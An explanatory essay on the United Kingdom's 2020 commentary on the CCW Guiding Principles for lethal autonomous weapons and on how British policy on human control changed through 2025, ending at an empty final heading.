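# The United Kingdom's 2020 commentary on putting the Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons into practice

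## The eleven Guiding Principles and the chair's request of 2020

On 1 September 2020 the United Kingdom submitted a commentary to a group of government experts that meets at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are, roughly, weapons that find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments had endorsed eleven Guiding Principles on such weapons the year before, and the group's chair had asked how each state put them into practice at home. Britain described human control as running through a weapon's whole life, from design to use. It also opposed a new treaty, and has since shifted its position on both points.

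### The convention and the weapons it discusses

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 125 parties in 2020. The convention's rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and a rule on autonomous weapons could be added as another. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

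Informal talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, took them over in 2017. Any party to the convention may take part, and campaigners and international organisations also attend. The group's mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that the parties kept the wording broad on purpose because, after three years of talks, they still held very different views of the problem.

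Most of the argument is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also obliges states to review a new weapon before using it. This weapons review checks whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own reviews, and Austria objected in 2019 that they therefore do nothing to build an international standard. An international panel of scientists warned that reviewers may find it hard to assess functions that depend on machine learning.

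LAWS have no agreed legal definition. Just Security's *An enduring impasse on autonomous weapons* describes them in shorthand as weapons that, once started, can nominate, select and attack targets with no further human intervention. Some already exist. A loitering munition flies over an area for hours, scans for targets and strikes one without clearance from an operator at that moment. The Israeli-made Harpy, for example, searches for the emissions of air-defence radars and dives into the source. States dispute whether the discussion should cover such weapons. Russia wanted the group to deal only with future systems, while India suggested defining LAWS by the ability to learn or to redefine a mission. Costa Rica and Peru found that too narrow. Most delegations could agree that autonomy is a spectrum and that the functions to watch are selecting and engaging targets.

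### What the principles contain and what they leave open

Ten of the principles date from 2018, when the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) listed them as "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and inserted one more, on human-machine interaction, as principle (c). The CCW's parties endorsed the full list that November. In paraphrase:

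- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
- (b) Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since machines cannot take over accountability. States should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines, in whatever form and at whatever stage of the life cycle, should ensure that use of the weapon complies with international law. Its quality and extent depend on several factors, among them the operational context and what the system can do.
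- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, in part by operating them within a responsible human chain of command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use.
- (f) Those who develop or buy such systems should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them.
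- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help them uphold the law.
- (i) Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

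The group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state could accept them without conceding anything about a treaty. The 2018 report had left open the possibility of a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, or no new legal measures.

Much of the list restates uncontested law. In *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by the British campaign group Article 36, Richard Moyes pointed out that no government had ever claimed IHL did not apply to these weapons. He also noted that the principles never mention human rights law, which governs the use of force outside armed conflict. His sharper complaint concerned accountability. Principles (b) and (d) keep a commander answerable for an attack, but the military may have authorised a system with so much freedom of action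 that the commander could not reasonably be held responsible for what it did.

Principle (c) comes closest to a rule on human control. It ties the human role to legal compliance and makes the extent of that role depend partly on the weapon system and its operational context, but it sets no minimum. The term "operational context" is also vague. Moyes observed that it could mean one specific operation or something as broad as use at sea. A navy whose officers approve every shot and one that launches loitering munitions and waits could both say they follow (c). Moyes thought the principle useful, though "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

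The negotiating record supports him here, although his organisation wants a treaty and so has reason to emphasise gaps. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states could not agree in 2019 on the type or degree of control needed at each stage of a weapon's life. States also disagreed about the word "control". The United States preferred "human judgment" and insisted that the group remove "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report, despite protests from Brazil and others.

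### Karklins's request and the answers

At the meeting where they endorsed the principles, the parties failed to agree to start work towards a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported. They instead gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2020, split between June and August, and told it to build on the principles in the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework". That wording could cover either a treaty or a handbook of good practice. The GGE was to make recommendations by the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, then planned for December 2021.

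Ambassador Janis Karklins of Latvia chaired the group in the first half of 2020. He asked states for their recommendations on that framework and, to this end, invited papers on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, quoted this wording in its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), submitted on 20 May. The campaign objected to the premise, arguing that the principles were meant to guide the talks and were never supposed to be their result.

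The pandemic made these papers more important than planned, because the June session was cancelled and writing was the only way to keep the discussion going. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page kept by a disarmament monitoring project, gives 1 August as the deadline. Several governments missed it. Israel and Italy dated their papers 31 August, and the United States and Britain dated theirs 1 September.

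The number of states that replied depends on what one counts. Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the yearbook's chapter on 2020, counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (a bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society groups. Minor (2020), in *‘Autonomous’ weapons*, counted 30 commentaries and working papers from states. Human Rights Watch (2021) also counted 30 submissions, from states parties and the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the names in its notes, 28 states wrote individually, the Non-Aligned Movement sent a paper, and nine states sent a joint one. Six of those nine, including Ireland and Mexico, had submitted nothing of their own, so the total is 34 states, not counting the other members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

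Karklins drew the answers together in a paper on their "commonalities". Its date is uncertain. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it under 1 September, the very date on the British commentary, while Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has 15 September. Bruun sets out the six points on which Karklins found recurring agreement:

1. IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
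2. The Guiding Principles hold for the entire life cycle of a weapon.
3. States need to do further work to determine what type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.
4. States need national measures to make sure that they can use LAWS lawfully.
5. Weapons reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
6. The CCW remains the appropriate framework.

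The third point is an agreement that the main question was still unanswered. Minor, of Article 36, nonetheless saw value in it because it showed that states generally accepted human control as the core of the work ahead. States differed on the status of the principles: Finland and France considered them ready for national use, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted them developed further.

By the time the group met, on 21–25 September, Ljupcho Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia had replaced Karklins as chair. Delegations could join online or send one person to the room. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020), 56 states took part, compared with an average of 90 at earlier meetings, and they made no decisions. Human Rights Watch found that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke, as well as the Arab Group, used the term "human control". At least 16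 of them spoke of "meaningful" human control, the campaigners' preferred standard.

Russia had submitted a written commentary but did not attend the September session. It opposed online and mixed meetings and wanted to wait until everyone could meet in Geneva, and it later maintained that the session had "no official status". Human Rights Watch reports that this dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November. The GGE's November session did not take place either, which Reaching Critical Will attributes to the pandemic. Bruun suspects that some states, Russia in particular, may have used the procedural dispute to stall the talks. The parties did not agree on a programme of work, meeting dates and officers until April 2021, when they did so in writing. Gjorgjinski's summary of the September discussion came out the same month, as a chair's paper rather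 than an agreed report. The national commentaries are therefore the fullest record of where governments stood in 2020.

### British policy before the commentary

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence repeated the pledge in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, calling human control an absolute guarantee of oversight, authority and accountability. The ministry also said that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

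The value of that second assurance depended on the definition of "autonomous". In a 2011 doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the ministry reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would understand what its commander wanted, perceive its surroundings and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed programmed rules in response to its sensors was only "automated", however complex the rules, unless it had a human level of situational understanding. The 2017 doctrine kept the core of this definition.

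Britain had in effect renounced a class of machine that did not exist. By its test the Harpy is an automated weapon, because it matches a radar signal to a stored pattern and attacks without understanding anyone's intent. The same is true of practically every weapon that other governments had in mind when they debated LAWS in Geneva. The United States, for example, asks only whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

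In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It argued that this limited the country's part in international debate and asked ministers to bring the definition into line. The government replied that June that the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change it.

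The pledge on human control was wider than the definition because it covered every British weapon, including automated ones, but its meaning was less clear. In Geneva in 2019, the UK was one of several delegations that offered substitutes for the phrase "human control", such as "human involvement" and "human supervision", as a compromise. An earlier British working paper had described control as exercised throughout the process of developing a weapon and choosing its targets. Moyes wrote that this paper and a later Australian one treated the problem as part of a mass of bureaucratic procedures. Both governments vouched for these procedures, but he thought none of them settled the most important questions.

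## What the UK said about human control

*UK commentary on the operationalisation of the LAWS guiding principles* described human control as central to the talks and as an area where states could make progress, as the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) noted in a letter to the defence secretary that November. The government also proposed that industry take a larger part in the discussions. Over the following months, British officials explained the position in more detail in a longer paper on the human role and a reply to the campaigners.

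### The British position under each principle

The UK based most of its position on principle (c), which concerns human-machine interaction. The UK Ministry of Defence (2021) told the campaigners that the GGE should examine this interaction over a weapon's whole lifecycle, "from development right through to end use". It also said that states should exchange good practice and map it against the same stages, which it expected would give the group a clear framework for putting its principles into operation. Such a map would organise what governments already do without obliging them to do more.

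The UK government later addressed responsibility and the chain of command, principles (b) and (d), when it described to the GGE its accountability measures at every stage. The stages run from the first concept through development, legal assessment and entry into service to the decision to deploy the weapon within a command structure and under rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom forces may use force. Many people therefore share the responsibility, but this does not answer Moyes's complaint about commanders who are answerable for attacks they barely influenced.

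The UK government had published its procedure for weapons reviews, the subject of principle (e), in 2016. *It Takes a Village* (2020), an article published two months after the commentary, describes the British position in the CCW as focused on reviews, "human-machine teaming" and whether autonomous systems can keep to the rules of engagement. Under principle (h), the ministry welcomed technology that helps forces comply with IHL, because it could better protect people who take no part in the fighting. Its letter does not cover hacking, proliferation or risk assessment, the subjects of principles (f) and (g).

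Britain also appears to have said little about limits on a weapon's time and area of operation. Minor counted at least 14 commentaries that raised such limits but does not list them. She cites other governments for each element of control she discusses, and never cites Britain. She cites them only as examples, so the omission proves little by itself, but Bruun also leaves Britain out when she names the delegations that suggested limits on tasks, targets, time and space. Her list includes Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

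British officials chose different terms in Geneva and at home. Bruun reports that in Geneva the UK and the United States favoured "human–machine teaming", which describes a division of labour but does not specify whether the human or the machine makes the final decision. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) lists neither country among the states that used the term "human control" at the September session. The ministry wrote to the campaigners at home that British weapons would "always be under human control".

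### One weapon from requirement to modification

British statements name the stages of the lifecycle but mostly do not specify who decides what at each one. Suppose, for example, the army wants a loitering munition with a camera and software that recognises armoured vehicles. The decisions would be divided roughly as follows.

1. Military staff and ministry officials write the requirement. They decide that the munition is for use against armoured vehicles only, that it can stay in the air for up to two hours and that an operator must be able to call off an attack.
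2. Engineers at the manufacturer design it. With the ministry they settle which tasks to give to the machine, a choice that the UK government says it supports with formal analysis. They also build the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the software treats as a match for a tank.
3. Test teams fly the munition over different terrain and record how often it misses a tank or mistakes a tractor for one. Officials then decide whether the error rate is acceptable, and in which conditions.
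4. Government lawyers carry out the weapons review. They might conclude, for example, that forces should not use the munition in towns.
5. Instructors train the operators. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a witness explained that personnel learn to make decisions from a weapon's characteristics, their knowledge of IHL and their rules of engagement.
6. Ministers and senior commanders issue rules of engagement for a particular campaign. These settle who may authorise a launch and against what. Lawyers help to draft such rules "in all cases", according to the UK government's *United Nations General Assembly resolution 75/138*, a submission covering 2020 to 2022.
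7. A commander learns that an enemy column is moving along a certain road. She estimates the likely harm to civilians, chooses the search area and the length of the flight, and orders the launch. The software then picks the individual vehicle.
8. Some months later the engineers retrain the software to recognise a new type of vehicle. Officials must decide whether the change calls for another legal review. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft under negotiation, would have states review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

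The people who make the first five decisions do not know where the munition will fly or who will be there. They set limits, such as the two-hour flight time, that the commander can narrow but not extend. They still have considerable influence, because a commander in the field cannot fix a bad target profile. She also depends on the testers and instructors to tell her what the weapon is likely to do.

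Many governments that wanted a treaty also thought about human control across a weapon's lifecycle. Human Rights Watch found that delegations that discussed control over weapons systems often wanted it throughout the lifecycle, and Pakistan called for meaningful human control "at all stages and times". The campaigners also accepted this approach, but doubted that control in the early stages could make up for a lack of it during an attack.

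### The expert paper of November 2020

In a letter earlier in 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked the British government for a paper setting out its views on the concept of human control. Article 36's *Moving towards detail and substance in autonomous weapons discussions* reproduces the letter. Britain submitted an expert paper to the GGE on 18 November. UNODA lists it as *The human role in autonomous warfare*, and Bruun describes it as further elaborating on the type and degree of human involvement.

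A letter that the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote two days later records two of the UK commentary's arguments. British officials gave "assigning responsibility and preserving dignity" as key reasons for keeping humans in control of force. They also expected humanitarian benefits from automating some tasks in the targeting process, the steps forces take to find, choose and attack a target.

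The appeal to dignity goes beyond the Guiding Principles. Under Principle (c), human involvement is meant to ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law, so a machine that complied perfectly might need no human supervision. The concern for dignity would still apply. Sri Lanka made this argument at the September session when it asked whether a machine should decide on a person's life or death "irrespective of how precise the target may be".

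Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two readings of international humanitarian law (IHL) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Some states and experts think IHL governs only effects, so a military may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others think IHL also requires humans to make certain judgements themselves. A government that values dignity for its own sake has a reason to insist on human judgement whether or not the law requires it, while one that mainly hopes automation will reduce civilian deaths can accept the first reading. British officials both valued dignity and hoped for fewer civilian deaths. These positions are compatible if Britain automates only tasks on which responsibility and dignity do not depend.

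The campaigners agreed with the two reasons but feared that British thinking "may disproportionally focus on the early stages" of research and development. Their concern applies especially to dignity. An engineer who writes a target profile knows nothing about the people the weapon will kill, so control at that stage can hardly respect them as individuals. Early control does more for responsibility, because investigators can trace a bad design decision to the person who made it.

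### The American and Austrian standards

*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) goes through all eleven principles and proposes conclusions or good practices for the GGE under several of them. It never uses the phrase "human control". Its standard is that weapons should "effectuate the intent of commanders and operators" to comply with IHL, chiefly by avoiding unintended engagements and keeping civilian harm low. To this end, developers should test a weapon until it performs as anticipated, and operators should be trained and certified to use it. The controls should show the system's status and let operators switch functions on and off.

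American officials also addressed the hardest case, in which a weapon selects and strikes targets the commander did not know about when activating it. They considered this lawful under certain conditions. A commander could use such a weapon in an area that is itself a military objective. She could also use it against a class of military targets, such as incoming projectiles, if the system can direct force against them reliably enough. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive, and the estimate should draw on what is known about civilians "within the area and during the time" of the weapon's operation. Feasible precautions might include warnings, monitoring and a self-destruct mechanism.

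The United States shared the British view that human-machine interaction runs through a weapon's whole life cycle, and concluded that designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators are each responsible under IHL for their own decisions. It added that unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". If the hypothetical munition hit a school bus because of a software fault, all of these people might have acted lawfully. Britain has a treaty duty to conduct weapons reviews, whereas the United States, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, treats them as good practice.

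Austria wanted binding rules, and in September it called for early negotiations on an instrument "ensuring meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning the selection and engagement of targets. According to Minor, Austria's commentary linked users' understanding of a weapon to legal compliance, and brought up controls on the context in which forces use the weapon and the task they give it. Austria also joined eight other states in a common paper. Human Rights Watch recorded Ireland, another of the nine, quoting a test from that paper at the September session. The test is whether people can supervise the system, prevent it from redefining its mission without human approval, and interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions.

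Under the American standard, the commander of the hypothetical munition would need good grounds to expect a lawful result. Austria would also consider the task and setting she had chosen, and whether her operator could still stop the attack. Britain promised that a person would be in control but did not specify what that person must be able to do. The American text gives a commander more guidance about area and time, although the British wording sounds stricter.

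### The letter and the ministry's reply

Representatives of ten organisations, including Amnesty International UK, Drone Wars UK and Article 36, signed the campaigners' letter of 20 November 2020. They asked the government to focus more on decisions on the battlefield. In their view, meaningful human control requires positive obligations to control where and for how long a system operates, and to specify its targets. They also asked for evidence of the humanitarian benefits of automation, and for case studies of how British forces control their existing sensor-based weapons, to make the talk of good practice concrete.

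The campaigners also asked whether policy had changed. On 8 November General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had told Sky News that Britain "could have an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots". The campaigners thought this conflicted with the promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

The UK Ministry of Defence's arms control centre answered on 4 January 2021 on behalf of the defence secretary, Ben Wallace. It wrote that policy had not changed and that "no UK weapons systems will be capable of attacking targets" without human control. The ministry repeated its support for work on the whole lifecycle and argued that a treaty could hamper useful technology. It did not mention General Carter, supply case studies or evidence of humanitarian benefits, or comment on location, duration or the specification of targets. The United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK)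 broadly welcomed the assurance on human control but wanted to see any research behind the argument about a treaty.

Taken literally, the assurance is very strong. It covers what weapons can do as well as how forces use them, and it would seem to rule out a munition that strikes a vehicle nobody has seen. But if setting requirements, testing, review and launch all count as human control, the assurance allows the same munition. The ministry did not say which reading it intended. Its earlier promise about "autonomous" weapons had the same ambiguity.

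### Limits on an individual attack

The campaigners' objection predates the commentary. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, described such control as the core element that growing autonomy challenges. In June 2020 SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross also focused on individual attacks. Their central question was how humans could keep their necessary role "in decisions to use force in specific attacks".

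One commander might launch the hypothetical munition over two square kilometres of open ground for ten minutes, after a drone crew has looked for civilians. Another might launch it over an entire district for two hours with no recent information. The design, testing, review and training are the same in both cases, and a person orders each launch, but the second commander knows far less about what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby. A description of the lifecycle does not distinguish between the two launches unless it includes some rule about the seventh step.

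The ministry could have replied that IHL already contains this rule. The second commander must also meet the law's requirements, and she may be unable to do so for a whole district two hours ahead. Boulanin and colleagues support part of this defence, concluding that using a weapon would be unlawful if its user could not limit its effects as IHL requires. But they also find that the law does not specify in general what type and degree of human involvement it requires. They leave states to settle questions such as how far in advance, and over how large an area, a commander may make the required judgements. An extreme case would therefore be unlawful, but lawyers could disagree about a launch over half the district for forty minutes.

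Britain could also point out that sensible limits vary with the setting. A weapon operating for two hours over empty sea may endanger nobody, while ten minutes over a town may be too long. This is a good argument against a single time limit for all weapons, but the campaigners had not asked for one. Minor accepts that the right level of control depends on the weapon and the context. She wants time, place and target to be the basic elements of control, with users setting limits on them for each attack. She also suggests that states consider limiting how many times a system may fire after activation. The ministry could have accepted that every attack needs such limits and still opposed a treaty.

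The objection therefore holds against the ministry's written answer, but perhaps not against British practice, since rules of engagement and commanders' orders may well fix an area and a duration for every launch. The case studies that the campaigners requested would have helped to settle this. They could have built on existing British statements. Earlier in 2020, Moyes had found in *UK policy on autonomous weapons* that these contained useful detail on human control, but that it was scattered and obscured by the government's insistence that no new law was necessary.

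The GGE later moved towards the campaigners' position on this point. Its 2023 report affirmed that states should limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so Britain accepted the kind of limits that the ministry had passed over in January 2021.

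## From human control to context-appropriate human involvement

On 1 November 2021, ten months after the ministry's letter to the campaigners, the defence minister Baroness Goldie gave the House of Lords a different assurance, that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence made the phrase official policy the following June, and governments of both main parties have since kept it.

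### The change of wording in 2021

The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" appears to be newer than the 2020 commentary. Campaigners who discussed the commentary at the time described its subject as human control, and in January 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence promised "human control" with no mention of context. The idea was older, since Principle (c), which Britain accepted in 2019, already made the extent of the human role depend partly on the operational context. Goldie added that qualification to the national promise.

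Goldie's promise was also narrower than the January letter, which covered what British weapons would be capable of and applied to attacks on any target. She described only what British forces do, and she spoke of lethal force. "Involvement" is also a weaker word than "control", since an engineer who tunes a sensor is involved in every attack that relies on it but doesn't control those attacks.

Several peers pressed Goldie on this, according to the transcript republished on Parallel Parliament (2021). Lord Lancaster asked where a person would intervene between targeting and firing, and she answered with the new phrase. Lord West asked whether a human would always make the decision somewhere in a chain of events that ends in a death, and she replied that all weapons must comply with IHL. Lord Coaker wanted an unequivocal statement that humans would oversee every lethal use of force. She told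 him that accountability could not pass to a machine, but this did not settle his question, since a commander can be accountable for a strike that nobody oversaw. When another peer asked again, Goldie repeated the phrase.

Computer Weekly ran the blunt headline *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons*. In *UK Stop Killer Robots*, UNA-UK called the new position "comparatively more ambiguous". That description is fairer, because Goldie announced no plan for such weapons but would not specify what a person had to do.

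### The policy of June 2022

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out how the armed forces would adopt AI. It requires context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can be "some form of real-time human supervision" or control through operational parameters, the ministry's term for limits that people set on a system before it operates. Officials decide case by case which form a weapon needs. The ministry argued that constant supervision could be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship is under attack from hypersonic missiles and its defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

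Under one of the policy's ethical principles, the duty holder (the person formally answerable for a system's risks) should also not accept the system into use unless satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks".

An annex on LAWS opposes creating or using weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, which it calls unacceptable. It also repeats that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them. It omits the old test that campaigners had long criticised, which asked whether a machine understands its commander's intent. The commitment therefore extends beyond the hypothetical machine Britain had previously renounced to existing weapons such as the Harpy, but how much it forbids depends on what counts as appropriate involvement.

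The ministry had consulted more than 100 experts on its ethical principles and convened an advisory panel that included Richard Moyes of Article 36. However, the ministry said the panel had no part in the policy on LAWS.

That summer, parliamentarians asked for details. The Bishop of Oxford wanted an assurance that weapons would remain under human supervision whenever a decision to take a life was made. UNA-UK noted that the government did not give it and repeated that control could also take the form of preset parameters. Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) records that the bishop also asked whether Britain would support a treaty against the weapons it had called unacceptable, and that Baroness Goldie said no. Lord Clement-Jones asked how officers would know which weapons and practices were acceptable. On 20 September Goldie replied that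 officials were still exploring how to deliver the policy, including "further elaboration of the concept". She added that, meanwhile, the military lawyers who review each new weapon would feed their findings into the instructions for its use.

### A warship and a town

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second. The crew has roughly 15 seconds before it hits. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), an operator who supervises an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. The ship's operator has a screen and a stop button but hardly any time to use them, and none to spare if several missiles arrive together.

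Most of the human control must therefore come earlier. The captain decides whether the threat justifies switching the defences to automatic, which directions they should cover and for how long. Engineers and officers decide what the system will treat as a missile. Speed is a very useful test. An airliner cruises at about a quarter of a kilometre a second, so a system that fires only at objects moving faster than one kilometre a second will not fire on any airliner. Slower missiles would need a different test and more caution. Someone must also watch nearby traffic and switch the system off when friendly aircraft or ships could be at risk.

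This arrangement works because the weapon only stops things that are already flying at the ship. iPRAW, an international panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, illustrated the point to the CCW's parties by comparing two systems. The first intercepts incoming munitions, and good design plus continued supervision could give people enough control over it. The second also fires back at the source, which requires someone to understand the situation there and make a legal judgement. If the warship's system could strike a launcher in a coastal village, a speed threshold would not protect the villagers.

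If the loitering munition from the earlier example were sent over a town to look for armoured vehicles, no single measurement would distinguish a tank from a bus as clearly as speed distinguishes a hypersonic missile from an airliner. Even a correctly identified vehicle may be parked beside people queuing outside a bakery. Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive depends on who is there, which can change within a minute, and software that recognises vehicles does not make that judgement.

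A person should therefore see the target and its surroundings shortly before the strike and be able to call it off. The munition can circle while the operator decides, so the time pressure that justified automatic fire at sea is mostly absent. If jamming cuts the video link, the munition should break off, because the operator can no longer judge the attack.

The policy's reasoning supports that role, but its text does not require it. Officials could instead approve preset limits, such as one street for five minutes after a drone crew has found it clear of civilians. Some officers would accept such limits and others would not, and both could cite the British standard.

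### The Lords inquiry and the government's response

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. One of its witnesses, Professor Christian Enemark, thought the government had made a good start. He was "very interested" in context-appropriate human involvement, according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, and thought the idea might gain support if people worked through its meaning. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, he made the familiar objection that the old British definition of an autonomous system seemed to leave out weapons that already exist.

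*Proceed with Caution*, the committee's report of 1 December 2023, found that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to form policy and take a full part in international talks. It proposed a test close to the American one, under which a weapon is "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by itself. A "partially" autonomous weapon would make only some of these decisions.

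The committee acknowledged that the British concept of human control was difficult to define. It said that whether control is sufficient depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well the operator is trained, and when, where and for how long forces deploy the system. It asked the government to embed human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and said this was particularly important in selecting and attacking targets.

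The government refused the definition in February 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) objected that the proposed wording covered what a system could do in one part of its lifecycle but not the controls around it. The government also feared that campaigners for a treaty would use any official definition as a starting point. The first objection has some force. According to the UK Parliament transcript, another witness had told the inquiry that a functional definition of this kind already covers air defence systems on warships. Under the committee's wording, Britain might have had to admit to owning "fully autonomous" weapons that most people consider acceptable. But the committee had not proposed to ban everything it defined, so the government could have adopted the definition and defended those weapons on their merits.

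The two sides were closer on human control. The government committed itself to "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. The 2022 annex had used "meaningful" only to describe the involvement.

The response also explained that context includes the purpose of use, the physical and digital environment, the likely threats and the risks of the system's behaviour. An engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". Human involvement means authorised and qualified people using their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what a system does. The government's examples include testing and operator training, targeting and monitoring during an operation, and investigations afterwards.

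This list is generous. It includes investigations, which can prevent the next mistake but give nobody control over the attack being investigated, and "influence" over a system, which is a low bar. The government did not say how much human judgement is required at the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target, although the committee had stressed this point. Critics told Computer Weekly that the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. Peers were divided when they debated the subject that April. Some wanted much more caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

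### The standard as a result to achieve

Later in 2024 Britain gave the UN Secretary-General its fullest statement of the standard. According to the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", sufficient to satisfy British policies, ethical principles and obligations under IHL. Officials would now have to show that the decisions of the people who had worked on a weapon added up to control, where previously a list of those people could have been enough. Britain still judges for itself whether the standard is met, and it wrote two of the three criteria, the policies and the ethical principles.

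The submission also defines "fully autonomous" weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. The government wrote that no state should develop or deploy them. The definition makes the British assurance partly circular, because a weapon stops being fully autonomous once the government considers the human role appropriate.

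The commentary also addresses Moyes's old worry about blurred responsibility. The government denied that a lifecycle approach shifts a commander's accountability to developers. It said developers must build a system that its user can rely on, but operators and commanders are accountable once forces deploy it. This makes it clearer who is answerable, but does not ensure that a commander who launches a munition over a town knows enough to deserve the blame.

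In November 2024 the ministry issued binding rules for its own staff, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They apply to all military AI, from personnel software to weapons, and several of them give the standard some practical content:

- For every agreed context of use, a project team must state where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is accountable. If the context changes, the team must examine the arrangement again.
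- Teams must analyse which functions belong to people and which to machines, so that humans remain in control of the system's effects and no gap in accountability opens.
- Measures must be in place to bound the system's behaviour. These may be limits on area, time or function.
- A team must rate the ethical risk of each use. The highest ratings go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. AI that helps to deliver physical force merits "special attention".
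- Staff must safely halt the use or development of a system that presents unacceptable ethical risks.

Under these rules, a team that had approved the loitering munition for open country could not send it over a town until someone had reconsidered the human role and recorded the decision. This is a real safeguard, which the 2022 policy had offered only in general terms. However, the rules do not specify what the human role should be. The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It also described the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

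JSP 936 also revives some of the old vocabulary. It still distinguishes autonomous from automated systems, but no longer requires an autonomous system to "understand" a commander's intent, only to act on high-level goals. It permits such systems as long as people remain appropriately involved, so the ministry can develop an "autonomous system" and still promise never to build a "fully autonomous weapon".

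In 2025 the United Kingdom restated the standard in a submission to the UN on military AI in general. It referred to "responsibility and accountability" exercised through context-appropriate human involvement, but did not mention meaningful human control. This wording is looser than that of 2024, though it does not necessarily signal a retreat, because the submission covered more than LAWS. The United Kingdom also promised to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons at all times.

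### Whether the phrase can mean almost anything

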